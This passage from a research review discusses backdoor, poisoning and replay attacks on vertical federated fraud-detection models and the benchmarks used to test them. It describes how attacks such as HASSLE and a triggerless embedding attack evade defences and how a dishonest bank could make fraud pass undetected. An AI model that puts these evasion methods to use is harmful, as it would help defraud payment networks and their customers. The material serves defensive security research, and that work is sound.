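VFLIP uses an autoencoder to reconstruct each party's embedding and treats a large deviation as a sign of tampering. Its scores on NUS-WIDE match those of a model that gives every record the same answer. In fraud detection, such a model might approve every payment. VFLIP lowered scores by at most about seven points in *HASSLE*'s tests, so BVBench's fixed settings may have contributed to VFLIP's failure.

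Detecting an attack may be easier for the network than repairing the score. Zhao and colleagues compared the largest absolute value in each embedding with the values seen in training. For effective attacks, the area under the ROC curve was close to 1, meaning the check nearly always ranked a tampered embedding as more unusual than an honest one. For attacks that succeeded less than 20% of the time, it was 0.6 to 0.7. The check needs no labels, but the network must see each bank's embeddings separately, which secure aggregation prevents. An attacker could also evade the check by keeping the numbers small, though most of the nine attacks included no attempt to do so.

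### Attacks towards the most common answer

On the Satellite dataset, almost every attack worked best when its target was the largest of the four classes. In fraud detection, the largest class by far is "legitimate", which is the label a fraudster wants the model to assign.

Part of this pattern could come from the way BVBench computes success, which would give a trigger with no effect a much higher score when the target is the more common answer. On the SWIFT data, HybridFL missed 25% of frauds and raised almost no false alarms. With such a trigger, it would still label nearly all legitimate payments and 25% of frauds "legitimate", so an attack with that target would have a success rate of about (100% + 25%)/2 = 62.5%. With "fraud" as the target, the rate would be about (0% + 75%)/2 = 37.5%.

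The calculation cannot explain the most extreme result, which came when Zhao and colleagues had each attack target all four classes at once. BackSplitVFL reached 100% success for the largest class and failed completely for the others. The model may be defaulting to the most common class when it receives an unfamiliar embedding. If fraud detectors behaved the same way, a hacker at Bank B might not need a carefully planted trigger.

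Some defences made the imbalance worse. On Satellite, VFLIP reduced attack success for the three smaller classes to below 10% but strengthened attacks towards the largest class. Gradient noise and normalisation showed similar trends. A defence that looks effective on average could therefore fail against attacks towards the largest class, which matter most for payment fraud.

These class-by-class results come from one dataset with fewer than 4,000 records. A test for fraud detection should count only the frauds the model would have caught without the trigger.

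On NUS-WIDE, two coordinated attackers with the same target did substantially better than one, while two with different targets interfered with each other. Hackers in two banks would normally both want fraudulent payments to pass, so a payment network cannot count on them to interfere with each other.

### Two attacks that BVBench does not include

HASSLE and a triggerless attack from February 2026 both avoid some of the weaknesses that BVBench exposed.

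In HASSLE, the attacker must know the number of classes and one training record with the target label. It uses the direction of the gradients to find more records with this label. It then replaces their embeddings with a single false embedding, which it improves after every batch using the gradients it receives. The attacker also trains its bottom model on its own unlabelled data before joint training begins, so that the top model relies more on the attacker's embeddings from the start.

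With two parties, HASSLE succeeded more than 99% of the time on four datasets and about 85% on CIFAR-100. On the Income dataset, it succeeded 100% of the time in making the model predict high income, the rarer answer. He and Chang chose this target because it is harder to reach and more useful to somebody seeking financial services. The result suggests that backdoors can push a model towards the rarer answer as well as the common one. In fraud detection, where the rarer answer is fraud, a dishonest bank might try to make a competitor's legitimate payments look fraudulent.

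HASSLE keeps its false embedding at the average size of the honest ones, so a check for unusually large values would probably miss it. The network might still notice a change in performance. On the Income dataset, the joint model's F1 score was 69.6% without poisoning and between 65.4% and 66.0% with it, although He and Chang see no evident drop.

The attack weakened when the attacker had little influence. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 99.8% with two parties to 52.9% with four, and it did poorly on all three photograph datasets when the attacker held less than 30% of each picture. On Income, its success rate still reached 100% with four parties.

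He and Chang also tested eight defences. Gradient noise, gradient compression and a method that unlearns suspicious records all left attack success on Income at 100%. The most effective defence on Income limited the size of the attacker's embedding and its weight in the top model. This halved attack success to 50.2% and left the F1 score at 62.7%. In a payment network, the same limits would also weaken an honest bank's warnings.

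Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Trigger Essential?*, argue that a passive party does not need to plant anything in the model. Their attacker follows the protocol throughout training and saves its embeddings. Using one labelled record from each class, it sorts the embeddings into groups and calculates the centre of its target group. During live scoring, instead of the true embedding, it sends an amplified version of this centre with a little random noise. Liu, Lou and colleagues call this a backdoor, but it is closer to the replay attack described earlier because the model is unchanged.

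With four passive parties, the attack succeeded between 85% and 94% of the time on four image datasets, while three trigger-based attacks, including VILLAIN, stayed below 12%. The comparison disadvantages the older attacks because they had only one labelled record per class. They inferred about 21% of the CIFAR-10 labels correctly, so they put most of their triggers on the wrong records. One of the three, BackSplitVFL under another name, reached 100% on Satellite in BVBench even though it had to outweigh 15 other parties. On Criteo, the only tabular dataset, all four attacks scored at least 99.9%, so the trigger made no difference.

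Because nothing unusual happens in training, defences that look for poisoned records or damaged neurons cannot detect the attack. Liu, Lou and colleagues designed a check for live scoring instead. The active party notes the largest embedding that each passive party sent during training and flags any larger one. This cut the attack's success from 94% to 0.1% on handwritten digits, but only from 89% to 63% on CINIC-10, a more varied set of photographs, where embeddings from honest parties also differ widely in size. They did not report a result for tabular data.

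In a payment system, the attacker might need little amplification, because only the network and one other bank contribute to each score. An audit that repeats Bank B's calculations would expose the false embedding, whatever its size, if the audit's sample included that payment.

### What a bank in a fraud consortium knows

Zhao and colleagues claim that no existing attack is feasible under realistic conditions. They define realistic conditions as those in which the attacker knows nothing about the task, not even how many classes there are or what they mean. Every attack they reviewed needs some of this information, so their conclusion follows from the definition.

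Their example is a maker of wearable devices that supplies data to an insurance company. The insurer does not have to say what it is predicting, so the assumption is reasonable there. *A Practical Clean-Label Backdoor Attack with Limited Information in Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) similarly objected that existing attacks need extra information that is hard to obtain in practice. Liu, Lou and colleagues disagree, saying that the parties work together on the training objective and typically share a few examples before training starts.

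The second view is more plausible for fraud detection, although this is an inference from how such consortia work, because no published experiment settles the question. Banks join to detect fraud, and they choose features such as account flags for this purpose. In the EU, they would also have to assess the effect on data protection before sharing information in an anti-money-laundering partnership, which they could hardly do without knowing what the model is for. The table compares what the attacks require with what a bank would have.

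| What the attacker needs | Attacks that need it | Would a bank have it? |
|---|---|---|
| At least one record with the target label | HASSLE and nearly all attacks in BVBench | Yes, almost any old and undisputed payment is labelled legitimate |
| The number of classes | HASSLE and some attacks in BVBench | Yes, there are two |
| Labelled records from every class | The triggerless attack and some attacks in BVBench | Usually, because its own customers report frauds |
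| The joint model's output probabilities | Two of the three versions of the hijacking attack by Qiu and colleagues | No, if the network keeps its scores to itself |

An attacker who wants payments to pass as legitimate hardly needs to infer labels, since payments picked at random are almost always legitimate. Label inference, the step that seems to have made VILLAIN fail in BVBench, would therefore take almost no effort.

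Examples of fraud are harder to get, because a hacker who controls only the computer that answers the network's requests may have no access to the bank's fraud cases. The network's labels may also differ from the bank's, as in the SWIFT data, where the label covers any abnormal payment.

A bank's knowledge of the task therefore removes the main reason for calling these attacks infeasible, but a backdoor still might not work. The rarity of fraud may weaken both a backdoor's trigger and the poisoning step in the hijacking attack. None of the five realistic datasets in BVBench is nearly as unbalanced as payment data, so the benchmark does not measure how much that rarity would protect a fraud detector.

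## Why robustness for fraud detection has been studied so little

Researchers have published dozens of papers on attacks against vertical federated learning, but hardly any of their experiments used data on financial fraud. The difficulty of studying vertical systems cannot by itself explain why researchers test these attacks on photographs and advertising clicks but rarely on payments.

### Counting the studies

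No published review seems to give separate counts of papers on attacks against horizontal systems, attacks against vertical systems, and vertical attacks tested on fraud detection. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), one of the larger reviews, screened 2,002 papers from 59 searches of six databases and kept 217. Its sample search terms, such as "federated learning backdoor attacks", do not separate horizontal systems from vertical ones. The 2022 review by Khan, ten Thij and Wilbik covers 136 articles on vertical learning in general, not only its security. It reports that work on federated learning concentrated on horizontal systems until 2018, and that the number of vertical papers rose significantly only from 2019.

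*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, gives a rough idea of the proportions from a small sample. It describes seven methods of poisoning a federated model, five for horizontal systems and two for vertical ones. One of the vertical attacks was tested on loan data and the other on photographs.

The studies described in earlier sections give a similar result. Eight of them report detailed experiments on changing a vertical model's answers: those led by Sánchez Sánchez, Pang, Qiu, Yao, Huang, Zhao and Liu, and *HASSLE*. Only Huang and colleagues used fraud records, and they balanced the classes artificially. These eight studies lean towards finance, since one used credit defaults and another used bankruptcies. The share of studies using fraud records is therefore probably lower than one in eight across the whole literature.

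Researchers still neglect robustness in vertical federated learning for fraud detection, although there is now a sizeable body of research on attacks against vertical systems in general. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 13 methods on backdoors alone, nine for planting them and four for stopping them. Liu, Kang and colleagues cite a paper on robust vertical learning from as early as 2021, and new work keeps appearing, such as *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (2025).

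### Vertical systems in the finance surveys

*The Role of Federated Learning in Improving Financial Security* (Kennedy, Hilal and Momeni, 2025) describes federated learning as a server averaging the banks' updates. It distinguishes collaborations between institutions from those between devices such as cash machines, but does not classify systems by how the data are split. It cites SecureBoost as an inspiration for a money-laundering detector, but in that project five simulated banks each trained a model on their own transactions.

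Kennedy and colleagues warn that an attacker could make a joint model ignore money laundering through a particular account number. But their overview of six financial applications, which lists reported performance, privacy techniques and limitations, has no column for resistance to attack.

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues say more about vertical systems, and describe an attack on loan data by Chen and colleagues (2024). This may be the closest that published work has come to testing a backdoor in a vertical fraud detector. The attack combines two techniques described earlier. It infers labels from the size of the gradients and puts a trigger on records that already have the target label. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on two loan datasets, with little loss in the model's ordinary performance. No one has tested whether the trigger would still work when fraud is as rare as in the SWIFT data.

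Some statements in the survey by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues go beyond the evidence. It describes vertical learning as common in credit and fraud work across institutions, although no vertical fraud detector is confirmed to be in live operation. It also describes backdoors as especially dangerous because they persist after the attacker leaves. However, a bank that leaves a vertical system stops supplying embeddings, so it can no longer present a trigger. The backdoor would remain useful only if the trigger could reach the model through a party that stayed.

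### How test rules change the result

Fraud detectors that belong to a single institution have attracted more attack research. In one study that Zeng, Zhao and colleagues summarise, flipping 5% of the labels in insurance data cut the recall of a fraud detector from 88% to 47%. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested attacks on several such models and found that the rules of a test can decide whether a model looks safe. (Several researchers worked on both papers.)

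They used four public datasets: card payments, online payments, simulated card payments and loans from the lending company Lending Club. Each attack alters a record slightly to change the model's prediction. The researchers compared four sets of rules:

- Unrestricted: the attacker may alter any field, even if the resulting record could not exist.
- Filtered: the attack runs in the same way, but the test then discards impossible records.
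- Repaired: the test corrects the record after each step of the attack, so that it obeys the main validity rule for that dataset.
- Repaired and masked: in addition, the attacker may alter only fields that a customer can influence, such as the loan amount or stated income, and not a credit bureau's records.

For loans, the main validity rule is that the monthly instalment must fit the other terms:

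instalment = A · r(1 + r)^t / [(1 + r)^t − 1]

Here A is the amount, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. An attacker who lowers the amount to $9,500 must also lower the instalment to $315.54. An attack that ignores this rule satisfies it only by chance, so the filter discards almost everything it produces.

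The table gives average results for a neural network over three runs.

| Data | Rules | Valid records that changed the prediction | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | No attack | – | 0.308 |
| Loans | Unrestricted | 3.7 | 0.105 |
| Loans | Filtered | 3.7 | 0.306 |
| Loans | Repaired | 2,071.0 | 0.105 |
| Loans | Repaired and masked | 2,832.3 | 0.105 |
| Online payments | No attack | – | 0.433 |
| Online payments | Unrestricted | 0 | 0.075 |
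| Online payments | Filtered | 0 | 0.433 |
| Online payments | Repaired | 93.7 | 0.079 |
| Online payments | Repaired and masked | 4.3 | 0.412 |

An attacker who keeps the instalment consistent lowers the loan model's AUPRC to 0.105, well below the roughly 0.20 that a random ranking would score on data with 20% defaults, even though the model appears almost unharmed in the filtered test. For online payments, limiting the attacker to fields that customers can influence prevents most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, because much of the useful information is in other fields.

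The rules also affect which model looks safest. Zeng, Bi and colleagues tested a neural network, boosted trees and a combination of models against another attack that needs only the model's outputs. For online payments, the neural network had the highest AUPRC in the unrestricted test and the trees had the lowest. Filtering reversed that order. Since filtering removes much of the attack's effect, the new order may mostly reflect how well each model detects fraud when not under attack.

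FraudBench includes no federated models, and its strictest rules assume that a fraudster cannot alter data held by an institution. In a vertical system, a dishonest bank can alter the data it holds. For that attacker, the 93.7 successful attacks on online payments may be a better guide than the 4.3, although the higher figure assumes that the attacker can alter every party's fields. A suitable test would let the attacker change only one bank's fields. FraudBench already sorts fields by who can influence them, so its public code would be a good starting point.

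Such a test would also need more data. Zeng, Bi and colleagues used a tenth of each dataset and set aside a fifth of that for testing, which left only about ten frauds in the card-payment test set.

### Ranking the explanations

The table ranks seven possible explanations by how well the evidence supports them. It treats whether each condition exists separately from whether it caused the lack of robustness tests for fraud detection. No study has tested the causes directly.

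| Explanation | Does the condition exist? | Did it cause the lack of fraud tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial data are confidential | Yes | Largely, for tests on real data from several institutions |
| Research has centred on privacy | Yes, especially in finance | Probably |
| Experiments use photographs and artificial splits | Yes | Partly |
| Attack studies favour neural networks over trees | Yes | Partly |
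| Many attacks have no public code | Yes, for backdoors | Conjecture |
| Few systems are in use | Yes, as far as outsiders can tell | Conjecture |
| Records rarely match across organisations | Not usually for payments | Unlikely |

### Confidential data

Real records from several financial institutions are rarely public. *VertiBench* (Wu, Hou and He, 2023) reports that privacy restrictions have left few real datasets for vertical learning. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues say that proprietary financial data make results hard to reproduce.

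Disguising data for publication can make them less useful for this research. The publishers of the card-payment data in FraudBench hid the meaning of most features with principal component analysis, which blends the original features into new, uncorrelated ones. As a result, researchers can't divide these features into those a payment network would know and those a bank would know.

But confidentiality cannot explain why researchers make so little use of public fraud data. They can split a public table between simulated parties as easily as they split images in half, and Huang and colleagues did this with card-fraud records. Swift's synthetic payment data already came divided between the payment network and the banks. HybridFL and HyFL used those data to build fraud detectors, but neither tested what would happen if a bank sent false inputs.

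### The focus on privacy

The SWIFT example suggests that researchers' priorities matter as well as access to data. The prize challenge rewarded privacy but not resistance to false inputs, and HyFL's threat model also focused on privacy.

The wider literature also emphasises privacy. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* covers only privacy, and Liu, Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey that covers only label leakage. The bibliography of *Multimodal Federated Learning* (2025) includes eleven papers on attacks and defences, mostly for vertical systems. All eleven concern leaks of features or labels, and one also covers an attack that replaces labels. One possible reason is that organisations choose federated learning mainly to protect their data, so researchers first ask whether it does.

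Research on vertical systems has since become more balanced between privacy and robustness. Ye and colleagues treat malicious attacks and privacy leakage as separate categories, and most of the backdoor attacks described earlier date from 2023 or later. Few of the newer studies use fraud data, so the focus on privacy explains the early lack of research on robustness for fraud detection better than the current one.

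### Photographs and artificial splits

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 13 backdoor methods, all of which were tested on datasets that do not reflect real vertical systems. All of the existing methods had results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, which gives researchers a reason to use it again so that they can compare a new attack with earlier ones.

Wu, Hou and He explain how an artificial split can mislead. Their analysis breaks a prediction down into what each party adds. For two parties with data X1 and X2, the probability of fraud is

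P(fraud | X1, X2) = P(fraud) · [P(fraud | X1) / P(fraud)] · [P(fraud | X1, X2) / P(fraud | X1)]

Each bracket is the factor by which one party's data change the estimate. Suppose 0.1% of payments are fraudulent. If the network's data raise the estimate for Anna's payment from 0.1% to 1%, and Bank B's flag on Ben's account then raises it to 20%, the network contributes a factor of 10 and Bank B a factor of 20.

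If researchers split the features at random instead, one party might receive the number of payments in the past day and the other the number in the past week. These figures overlap so much that the second party's factor would usually be close to 1. In the real vertical datasets that Wu, Hou and He examined, the parties' features were only weakly correlated, whereas dividing a single table equally tended to produce strongly correlated features.

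Correlation helps a network detect false answers, but it can also help an attacker who holds few features, as in the bankruptcy experiment. Artificial splits can therefore make a system look safer or more vulnerable than it is.

VertiBench lets researchers control how important each party is and how strongly the parties' features are correlated. To vary importance, it assigns features to parties at random, using probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. With settings of 9 and 1, for example, the first party holds 90% of the total importance on average. To vary correlation, it searches for a split whose correlation is at a chosen point between the lowest and highest possible.

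VertiBench and another benchmark, MARS-VFL, also supplied the five realistic datasets in BVBench, none of which are financial. Zhao and colleagues judge that both offer little or no support for testing backdoors. Researchers who want to test attacks on fraud detection therefore have to combine fraud data, a sensible split and attack code themselves. That takes work, but a fraud table is no harder to split than a photograph, so the need for artificial splits only partly explains why robustness for fraud detection has been studied so little.

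### Trees, code and deployments

Fraud detectors often use decision trees, while studies of attacks on vertical federated learning mostly use neural networks. Zeng, Bi and colleagues describe boosted trees as a common choice in production. Zhao and colleagues limited BVBench to neural networks because most recent research on vertical learning uses them.

Many attacks use the gradient to find the small change that would affect the model's output most. This does not work for a tree, whose output stays the same until a record crosses a threshold and then jumps. An attacker can instead try many changes and observe the results. On the online payments data in FraudBench, such an attack took 21 times as long on boosted trees as on a neural network, but it lowered the trees' AUPRC to 0.037 in the unrestricted test. Researchers could also have tested attacks on neural networks, which can detect fraud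 too, as HybridFL shows.

Missing code is another practical obstacle. More than half of the 13 backdoor methods have no official code, so researchers must rebuild these before testing them on payments. Zhao and colleagues needed over 20,000 lines of code for the attacks and defences in BVBench, and contacted the original developers when they could not reproduce a result.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) hypothesize in *TabularBench* that a lack of standard benchmarks has slowed research on attacks against tabular data in general. Neither missing benchmarks nor missing code explains why researchers with working code rarely chose fraud data. If missing code was the main obstacle, tests on fraud should become more common now that BVBench provides nine attacks.

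The small number of deployments may also discourage this research. Without live systems, there are no incidents to investigate, and few banks need their systems tested. But researchers have attacked many vertical systems that no company runs, including classifiers for photographs cut in half. The lack of research could also be a reason for the small number of deployments, if banks avoid vertical systems because nobody has shown that they are safe.

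### Matching records across organisations

Wu, Qin and colleagues found a low rate of full matches among Wikidata databases, which might suggest that vertical learning is almost never possible. The table gives their full results, averaged over ten samples of 1,000 databases each.

| Features in common | Records in common | Average share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 25.4% |
| Some | None | 70.9% |
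| Some | Some | 3.5% |
| Some | All | 0.2% |

These shares depend heavily on the definitions. A full match requires both tables to contain exactly the same records, so a bank and a shop that share a million customers would not qualify if either had any others. But a "potential pair" can be any two databases linked through a chain of others, even if the two share no features.

The tables also have only 118 rows on average, so they are poor substitutes for the records of companies that serve the same people. Even the 0.2% may be too high. Wu, Qin and colleagues formed a million pairs by pairing each database in a set of 1,000 with every database in the same set, and they did this for each set. If they kept the 1,000 pairs of a database with itself, these would make up 0.1% of the total and could account for about half of the full matches.

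Banks can match payments by account number, so poor matching is unlikely to explain the lack of tests on payment fraud, though it may explain why vertical learning is rare in other fields.
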